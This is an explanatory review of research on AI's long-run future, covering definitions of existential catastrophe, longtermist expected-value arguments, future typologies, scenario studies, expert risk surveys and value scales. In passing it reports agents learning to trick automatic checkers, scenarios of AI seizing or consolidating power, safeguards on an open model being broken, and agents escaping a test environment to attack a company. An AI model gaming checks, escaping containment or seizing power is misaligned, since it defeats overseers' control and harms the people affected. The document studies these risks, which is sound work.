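# Mapping the Long-Run Futures of AI: Which Outcomes to Avoid, and How to Steer Under Deep Uncertainty

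## Background: the question and the terms it uses

Research on the long-run future of AI is about where civilisation could end up, over centuries and far longer, if machines come to do most of what humans now do. Part of the work describes which futures are possible, how they differ and how likely each one is. The rest is practical, because some choices people make in the next few years may permanently rule out certain futures. Philosophers have written much of this research, drawing on economics and policy analysis, and they disagree about how good particular futures would be as much as about how likely they are.

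Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. The main reason to expect either to change the course of history is speed. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed imagining that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025, including the hydrogen bomb, the internet, decolonisation and the fall of Soviet communism, had happened within ten years. Three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day. People would still think, and parliaments would still deliberate, at their old pace. MacAskill granted that the compression would be uneven, because mathematics could advance quickly while drug trials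 and particle colliders would still take years. He also said that he had no idea what a good society containing humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, and that the companies trying to build AGI had not described one either.

### Trajectories, expected value and longtermism

A trajectory is the path civilisation takes over the whole of its future, as distinct from its state at any one date. One way to picture it is as a line through a space with many dimensions, such as technological capacity, coordination and wisdom, where each point on the line is the condition of civilisation at one moment. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, prefers a plain curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve, v(t), is the value that humanity realises at time t. If the future lasts for τ years and the average height is v̄, the value of the whole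 future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ, which equals v̄ × τ.

The coming century is worth about 100 × v₀, where v₀ is the height of the curve today. Dividing the value of the whole future, v̄ × τ, by this amount gives the number of present centuries that the future is worth, (v̄ / v₀) × (τ / 100). A typical species in humanity's position could expect about 10,000 more centuries. If those centuries were on average ten times as good as this one, the future would be worth 100,000 times as much as the present century, and Ord thinks that each factor could quite possibly reach a billion. The method works only if value can be assigned to dates and added up, so it cannot accommodate a view that ranks futures by, for example, the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

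Since nobody knows which trajectory will come about, most of this literature compares actions by expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Because possible futures differ so much in size, the largest scenario to which a reader gives any real credence tends to dominate the sum. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) illustrates this with a future of 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. The paper's scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, for a civilisation that stays on Earth about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, to 10⁴⁵, for digital minds spread across the Milky Way.

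Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with ensuring that the far future goes well. Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger thesis that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. "Far" means roughly a hundred years from now and later. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tries to make precise the natural objection that effects this distant may be so nearly impossible to predict that near-term considerations determine which option is best, however much is at stake later.

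### Existential catastrophe

The most widely cited definition of an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013). It is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, applies this definition to specific cases, where its wording becomes less clear.

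Extinction alone is too narrow a test of which outcomes to avoid, because some outcomes that humanity survives could be about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently. Extinction is also slightly the wrong test, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and being replaced by a successor species with minds like ours need not be a loss.

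"Potential" is harder to define. It can't just mean the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The takeover would be a catastrophe, but this definition wouldn't count it as one, because the best future would still be possible and humanity's potential would hardly have fallen.

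An existential catastrophe could instead be defined by how much value an event actually turns out to destroy. Then nobody living under the new dictatorship can be sure whether a catastrophe has happened, since the regime might yet collapse. Ordinary acts could also count as catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road changes, in tiny ways, who meets whom and which children are born, and if one of those children founds a permanent tyranny, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this result arguably a little strange, but doesn't think it rules out the definition.

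Her own preference is for lost *expected* value. Let E be the expected value of what is to come, judged on present evidence, E(C) the same quantity if event C happens, and E(X) the same quantity if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction; she suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. Set E at 100 and E(X) at 0, and suppose that life under the dictatorship is worth almost nothing. A takeover with a 1% chance of escape leaves an expected value of about 1, so it destroys 99 of the 100 units and passes the test easily. Helping the stranger doesn't, because nobody could have foreseen its effects.

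One remaining puzzle is a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over and people hope to overthrow it, but only its inner circle knows that AI has made it permanent. Years later everyone finds out, and the public's estimate of expected value collapses. If E(C) means expected value after *learning* that C has happened, the discovery itself counts as the catastrophe. Greaves proposes counting only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. (This is called counterfactual imaging, and it comes from the decision theory of cases where an act is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't help cause it.) She doesn't consider her arguments conclusive. She also accepts that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the evidence available to the person judging it. Her benchmark assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral views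 deny. Two informed people can therefore disagree about whether the same event would be an existential catastrophe without either misusing the term.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Some uncertainty about the long run is factual, and better science can remove it. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know from better physics that this was impossible. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because people have to act on the evidence they have at the time.

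Empirical evidence can't settle a disagreement about values, or one person's uncertainty about which values are right. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) compares two utilitarians who could share every factual belief about the technology that would let humanity settle space. One wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, whoever lives them, and should always choose safety over speed. The other cares about particular people, chiefly those now alive, and so has a reason to hurry, because present people will almost certainly die of old age if the technology arrives late. This second utilitarian has to balance that loss against the risk of a disaster that kills everyone.

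There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly die out includes nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence. It also has an entry headed "Something unforeseen", because, he says, it would be foolish to think the list complete. We can assign that entry a probability, but we can't say what belongs in it or design a safeguard specifically against it. Philosophers call this condition unawareness. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) covers it in the same entry as deep uncertainty and cluelessness. Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an action's consequences are good or bad on balance.

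Deep uncertainty, a term from policy analysis, covers most of the uncertainty about AI's long-run future. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links the main driving forces, the probabilities to put into the model, or how to value the outcomes. The first two are questions of fact, while the third is a question of value. They also account for unawareness by warning that forces quite unlike today's, and hard to imagine from today's experience, may dominate the long-term future.

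Deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as from not knowing. Two governments that are each certain of their own forecast face it when their forecasts conflict and they have to decide together. Lempert and colleagues had seen long-range prediction fail, from the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* to the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War, which hardly anyone expected. They proposed asking which actions today are consistent with our long-term interests, given that people in the future will make their own decisions, rather than asking what the long term will bring.

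### From extinction to every lasting effect

The field began with the fear that humanity might destroy itself. Bostrom argued in 2002 that there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the very rare asteroid or comet large enough to kill everyone. The nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union then created a serious one. His paper widened the subject by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. It defines a risk as existential if it is global and "terminal", which covers permanent crippling as well as death. A future in which humanity survives but can never achieve much therefore belongs in the same class as extinction.

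Some readers think this sets the bar too high. *Calamity Theory* objects, in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, that planet-wide events that cause mass suffering fall into a lesser category as long as humanity can recover from them. That is a fair description of the scheme. Bostrom himself says a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would count as endurable, though he immediately adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. He ranks events by their effect on the whole future, and anyone who rejects that standard has good reason to reject the ranking.

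A year later, *Astronomical Waste* made the argument that put existential risk at the centre of the field. On Bostrom's most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million, so reducing the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be by far the highest priority. He later turned this into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

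The argument compares safety with speed, but not with making a surviving civilisation *better*. Later work addressed this omission. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that what matters most is the general trajectory along which our descendants develop, a claim that allows for improvements of any size. Others adopted the term "trajectory change" for an action that improves the long-term future other than by preventing existential catastrophe. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such a change must be "sticky", because an improvement that fades after a generation doesn't change the long-term future.

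This line of work has since come to focus on AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) argues that values, institutions and the division of power may become locked in during the coming century, meaning that civilisation would be extremely unlikely ever to change them. It also argues that the arrival of AGI could be one of the moments when this happens. Decisions about the legal rights of digital beings or the ownership of resources in space might then shape everything afterwards, even without an extinction. *Better Futures*, a collection from the research organisation Forethought, includes practical proposals such as preventing autocracy after AGI and making explicitly temporary commitments.

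### Why the question is now treated as urgent

How much of this is urgent depends on when AGI might arrive, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond that length.

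AI companies also report that AI is taking over part of the work of building AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so the figure warrants some caution. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an automated research intern and set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

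Forecasts of AI progress remain very far apart. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, is near the fast end. It estimated that METR's task lengths double every 4 to 4.5 months. If that held, the tasks would grow six to eight times longer each year. In July 2026, the community forecast on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median of 2050 among the institute's expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

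Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. The Institute's panel had to judge when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a far stricter test than most. But much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether present trends will continue. MacAskill acknowledged in 2025 that superforecasters did not share his expectation of very rapid change. He said he had come to expect it because people who reasoned from the details of a technology had recently predicted better than those who extrapolated from the long historical average. The Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

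## How possible futures are sorted and turned into scenarios

The simplest way to describe the long-run future is to divide it into a few named categories. This takes very little data, but the categories come without dates or probabilities. Scenario studies turn combinations of chosen variables, such as how fast AI improves, into dated stories. Expert surveys turn the judgement of people who work on AI into numerical estimates. The three methods also cover different periods, which makes their results hard to combine.

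### Typologies of the very long run

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In extinction scenarios, humans die out long before the universe becomes uninhabitable. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly advances and falls back without passing a certain level. On a plateau, technology advances to some level and then stops. In posthumanity scenarios, technology changes people, or whatever succeeds them, so much that the word "human" no longer fits well. On a graph of technological capacity over time, extinction would be a line that ends, recurrent collapse a sawtooth, plateau a line that levels off, and posthumanity a line that rises beyond the top of the graph.

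A decade later, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to turn the subject into a field of study in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They proposed four classes of trajectory: status quo, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is; catastrophe, in which one or more events do it great harm; technological transformation, in which a radical breakthrough changes its course; and astronomical, in which it expands beyond Earth. Their graph plots an unspecified overall measure of civilisation's size, whereas Ord's plots value. They left the axis unlabelled so that people with different ethical views could supply their own measure, and they note that a graph of average wellbeing or inequality might look quite different.

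Their definition of human civilisation is just as broad. It includes any civilisation that traces back to people alive today, even one run by machines that humans or their descendants engineered. On this definition, human civilisation would have survived and grown even if such machines replaced every human and then settled the galaxy, a future many people would call a catastrophe.

The classes also overlap, since a technological breakthrough could lead to disaster or to space settlement. The boundary of the status quo is especially hard to draw. World population is still growing, but more slowly each year, so the growth rate will change even if the present trend continues. Baum and colleagues settled for defining the status quo as a future that people today would broadly recognise, and they include the United Nations' projected range of about 9.5 to 13.5 billion people in 2100. They doubt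 that any such trajectory can last into the distant future. Present trends may also lead away from the status quo, because some forecasts of catastrophe extrapolate environmental damage and some forecasts of transformative AI extrapolate improvements in computer hardware.

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark asked a narrower question, whether and how humans and superintelligence might end up living together. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises his twelve answers for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In the "libertarian utopia", property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, superintelligences and uploads (human minds copied into computers). Under the "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Some scenarios contain no superintelligence. In the "egalitarian utopia", according to Innovation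 Vista's summary, people lack an incentive to build it. In others, humanity dies out, and either AI replaces it ("conquerors" and "descendants") or nothing does ("self-destruction").

| Typology | What separates its categories | Who holds control? | How many actors? | Do humans persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: four families | Survival and level of technology | Not covered | Not covered | No in extinction; open in posthumanity |
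| Baum and colleagues: four classes | Growth, decline or continuity of civilisation | Not covered | Not covered | Left open, because successor species and machines count as human civilisation |
| Tegmark: twelve outcomes | Relations between humans and superintelligence | An AI, owners of property, or nobody, depending on the outcome | One ruler in some, many parties in others | Yes in some; in others AI or nothing replaces them |

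Baum and colleagues would classify both Tegmark's benevolent dictator and his libertarian utopia as technological transformations, although most people would care a great deal which one they lived in. These broad classes cover almost every future because they leave out such differences. Tegmark's list of twelve outcomes includes them, but the list doesn't follow from a rule, so there is no way to check whether twelve are enough.

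### Scenarios built from chosen variables

A category that covers a billion years is little help to a minister who has to decide on a policy this year. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers and organised it around two variables, how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. AI might automate enough of its own research to advance rapidly towards general-purpose agents, or progress might level off and leave narrower tools. One dominant actor might develop the most advanced AI, or several competitors might. The paper describes five scenarios, each with two endings.

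In the Plateau scenario, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, progress is steady and a few firms come to dominate by selling capable agents, until a world of tireless digital workers emerges or the firms grow too powerful for governments to challenge. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows development, after which either AI advances cautiously under control or competition restarts the race. In Arms Race, governments back the largest projects, which leads either to war after an invasion of Taiwan or to a long standoff between rival blocs. Takeoff, the fastest scenario, can end with AI systems consolidating power for themselves or with advanced AI spread among developers around the world.

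Two variables with two values each allow only four combinations, so they can't have produced five scenarios by themselves. They are a guide for readers, and the study itself uses a larger set of variables.

Plateau, for example, has two endings that share a single history until 2027. In that history, developers run out of high-quality text from the internet. They train agents by trial and error against automatic checkers, but the agents learn to trick the checkers, and investors lose patience. Early in 2027, a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

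In this pair, the technical failure leads to the better future. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash and a "bright winter" follows, in which cheap tools remain in wide use and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, the result is "decentralised mayhem". Within four months a rival has a comparable model, which it releases with open weights, so anyone can download and alter it. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards in December 2027. Hackers then attack retailers, logistics networks and town governments, and the United States, the European Union and China hastily ban the open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

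CFG wants policymakers to test a policy against the whole range of endings and keep what works across them. This doesn't require any one scenario to be accurate, and Plateau, written in April 2025, is already outdated. It assumes that agents will keep losing track during long tasks through 2026, but METR's measurements had contradicted that assumption by May. Progress could still level off, but at a much higher capability than Plateau assumes.

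### Crossing the variables: morphological analysis

CFG chose its storylines using morphological analysis, which lists the main variables of a problem, combines their values in every possible way, and removes the combinations that make no sense. CFG began with 25 candidate variables and kept those that could change major decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It also dropped public backlash, because backlash would act through other factors, such as whether companies keep building larger models and whether governments sign a treaty.

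Nine variables remained, each with a yes-or-no definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. The nine variables give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, far too many to write up, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of incompatible values.

One pair that the study removed was an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. Removing it eliminated 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, because the other seven variables could each still take either value. The reasoning was that AI would probably not become a pressing matter of national security without the rapid gains from automated research. This is open to doubt, because the study defines the arms race as both governments launching very large projects to gain a decisive advantage, and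 they might do so because they *expect* automated research, years before anyone achieves it.

A future's absence from the final ten is not evidence against it, because CFG also deleted some futures without claiming they were implausible. It left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, explaining that misuse matters more for policy. (The published rule for this deletion mistakenly lists open models with guardrails that fail, which is the combination CFG meant to keep.)

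The team grouped what was left into about ten storylines and showed them to 20 outside experts, none with direct ties to industry. In the first draft, the team assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Some experts expected a long and more measured rivalry instead, so the team added this as a separate ending. CFG decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted readers to take every path seriously.

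### One story told in detail

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, took the opposite approach in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), writing out a single timeline that tracks the growth of computing power, breakthroughs in algorithms and the incentives of institutions. *AI 2027* (2025), his project's later and better-known scenario, covers conflict between the United States and China and the possibility that AI systems seize control.

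A grid of variables can include open-weight models and failed guardrails without putting them in order. Someone writing a single story has to decide which came first, who noticed and what they did about it, which exposes gaps in the reasoning. The writer also has to supply numbers that later events can prove wrong. *AI 2027* projects that the leading American company's computing power will grow 3.4 times a year. CFG used this as a reference point and started its own scenarios at rates from 2.5 times a year, in Plateau, to 3.5 times, in Takeoff. If those starting rates held for five years, computing power would grow about 100 times in Plateau and about 525 times in Takeoff, although growth slows in all of CFG's scenarios.

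However, each detail added to a scenario lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, because a chain of events can't be more probable than its least probable link. Yet added detail often makes a story feel *more* believable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In the decentralised mayhem scenario, for example, the big training run must succeed, a rival must match it within months and then publish the weights, someone must break the safeguards without spoiling the model, defenders must react slowly, and rival powers must agree on a ban. If each of these six steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, and specifying a date would lower it further. Some lessons from the scenario are much more robust than the scenario itself. For instance, nobody can recall model weights once they are on the internet, whether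 or not the other five steps occur.

### Asking researchers for probabilities

Survey teams use a scale of outcomes instead of stories. They ask AI researchers to give probabilities for five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter standard than AGI. On the scale, rapid growth in human flourishing is the example of an extremely good effect, and human extinction is the example of an extremely bad one.

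The organisation AI Impacts ran the main series of surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the same scale. The 2023 figures below come from 2,704 responses and appear in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | 2019 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
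| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% | 9% |

Each column of medians adds up to only 75%, because medians, unlike means, need not total 100%. If three people give an outcome 0%, 10% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 33%, so the median doesn't reflect the minority with strong expectations. The 2023 means add up to 100%, and at both extremes they are about twice the median. Some researchers evidently consider a very good or very bad future far more likely than their colleagues do.

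The median respondent has also become less hopeful. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported 2016 medians of 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. By 2023 the median for extremely good had fallen to 10%, while the median for extremely bad had dipped in 2019 and then returned to 5%. Different samples may explain some of this, particularly the small changes in the extremely bad figure. The total probability given to bad outcomes has been fairly stable. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, and the 2023 means for those two outcomes add up to 27%.

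In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report that 59% of respondents who leaned towards pessimism still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome, so these averages are not a compromise between separate camps of optimists and pessimists.

AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, summarizes the main results. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean estimate was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three wordings of the question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

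The AI Impacts survey's figure of 10% for human extinction or disempowerment is a rough guide at best. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to. Wording also strongly affects the answers. The median forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain a gap of 56 years between two descriptions that sound so similar. The 10% figure could be similarly sensitive to wording.

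The question behind the researchers' 10% also has no deadline, so nobody can convert that figure into a yearly rate. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* compares several other risk estimates by making this conversion. In a forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, which is about 1 in 2,500 a year. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. The site compares these rates with the 1 in 10,000 a year that society tolerates for the failure of an existing dam.

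Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of whom gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the three companies, put the chance at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. Palisade admits that it found its subjects through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The survey is much better evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, even with its low response rate.

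One way to fix the missing deadline is to ask about a specific year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies, to estimate how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Their estimates rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026. These forecasts can eventually be scored, but the scale measures only the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad.

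The five-point scale separates good futures from bad ones, but its categories are broad. A healthy, prosperous Earth and a flourishing civilisation across the galaxy would both count as extremely good, even if the second were worth a billion times more. At the other end, painless extinction and endless torture fall into the same category.

### Where the methods fall short

The stories in CFG's study end between 2029 and 2032, while the typologies cover periods of up to billions of years, and almost nothing connects the two. In the "silicon blackmail" ending, for example, a handful of companies control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. That situation could end within ten years or last as long as civilisation does, and the study doesn't specify which long-run family it belongs to. Baum and colleagues compare studying only the next few decades to a drunk looking for his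 keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. The comparison is fair, but it also points to a weakness in their own field, because much less can be known about the distant future.

No method can include what nobody has thought of. Bostrom could add a line for "something unforeseen" to a list of risks, but a grid of variables has no place for one. Only one of the candidate variables CFG lists concerns the minds of AI systems, and it is about whether the public *believes* they are conscious. If trillions of AI systems really are conscious, that might matter more to the value of the future than all nine variables in the grid. Surprises can also arrive before a study is finished. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models during CFG's study, CFG changed one of the Takeoff endings in response.

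People in scenarios can also be implausibly passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises this objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. In the two accounts he examines, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The history of technology gives little reason to expect that. Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could change this course: people organise and others organise against them, countries adopt AI at different speeds, and individuals grow attached to the technology or rebel against it.

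Expectations can cause events, as when a bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people anticipating superhuman AI, which could happen before such AI exists. On this view, CFG seems wrong to have deleted futures with an arms race but no automated research, since expecting superhuman AI could be enough to start a race.

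Some recent evidence supports Jedlička. In September 2026, SMARTmania reports, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. A story in which technology alone determines the outcome would have no room for such a response. Still, calling for restraint is easier than exercising it, and Irving thinks the companies could simply stop on their own. Jedlička's argument also doesn't justify calling the gradual scenarios "rather unlikely". He has shown that people might resist, which is a good reason to add branches to the story, but he doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed. In his own example of a bank run, people's reactions cause the disaster.

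*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) raises a concern about how scenarios affect the people who read them. It compares a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. It concludes that each outlook treats the path of technology as fixed and so narrows the policies that governments consider. The evidence for this is thin. The paper uses only one text per outlook, and it describes the first as calling for an international halt or strict regulation and the last as holding that people can reshape AI or refuse it. Both positions assume that the path can change. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that a government may neglect options that appear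 in none of the popular stories.

### What the RAND review recommends

The most thorough recent assessment of these methods is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND. It covers surveys, prediction markets, scenario analysis and models that extrapolate from computing power. Language models wrote most of the first draft and sometimes invented papers, so the researchers checked every citation. They do not claim that the review is systematic.

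Some researchers have found that forecasts made with different methods have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they take this as a stronger signal than any one forecast. But very few of the predicted dates have passed, so nobody can say which forecasters deserve trust. Even when they use the same definitions, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree.

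The review mainly recommends that governments plan for AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, rather than around single-number forecasts. Defence planners do the same when they prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Plans should include triggers for rethinking them, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The closest public figure to the second trigger is Anthropic's 26% for the share of research its models lead, which measures something slightly different and covers only one company.

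Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any available policy would change that chance. A forecast of what would happen with and without an international agreement would be more useful. Most of their other proposals concern better evidence: independent tests of influential forecasting models, evaluations that companies cannot train for, and closer monitoring of how much AI research is done by AI.

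The review assumes that investment and progress will continue roughly as they have, and it mentions a long stagnation only briefly. CFG's study addresses this gap with a full Plateau scenario.

Better forecasts would not settle what to do because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently if they want different things or will tolerate different risks. AI researchers are divided over how fast the field should move. When AI Impacts asked them which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, 34% chose faster than today's, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace, according to Portfolio.

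## How value is assigned to futures, and how rare very good ones may be

The five-point scale in the surveys of AI researchers puts a healthy Earth and a flourishing galaxy in the same category. To measure how much they differ in value, we need a scale that gives each future its own number. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) proposes one and uses it to argue that many futures nearly everyone would call wonderful may achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

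### A scale built from gambles

On this scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. Extinction means that humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. A best feasible future is one so good that a very well-informed observer would expect only one future in 10,000 to be better.

To place any other future F, imagine a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Then find the p at which the gamble is exactly as good as having F for certain:

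v(F) = p, when F is exactly as good as a probability p of a best feasible future and 1 − p of extinction.

Suppose F is a future in which Earth stays peaceful and prosperous for a billion years but no one settles other stars. If someone thinks F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of success, then F is worth 0.3 to them. On that view, replacing certain extinction with F would do as much good as raising a future's value from 0.6 to 0.9.

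A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5. Equal increases are worth the same anywhere on the scale, so going from 0.45 to 0.55, which crosses the mostly-great threshold, is worth exactly as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2. Futures worse than extinction have values below 0.

The numbers exist only if the moral view ranks uncertain prospects consistently. It must compare any two prospects, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. When one prospect ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be equally good. Mixing a third prospect into both sides of a comparison with the same probability must not reverse the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking that satisfies these conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory, can be represented by numbers. A view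 can satisfy all of them without being consequentialist. For example, someone may think a gamble is better than a guaranteed future but still think it wrong to choose the gamble, because of what it risks on other people's behalf.

The scale's fixed points are a little imprecise. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online summary of the essay, commented that extinction could mean a violent end or a pleasant decline over a million years, which are hardly equal in value. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have specified near-term extinction. In another comment, a reader asked whether the best 0.01% of futures might contain most of the value, which would make 1 a poor stand-in for the top of the scale. This second doubt is more serious because, on a view that values scale or perfection without limit, the few futures above the 99.99th percentile could be far more valuable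 than those at it.

### What common-sense utopia could hide

The essay's test case is a future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Many people would say there isn't much left to improve.

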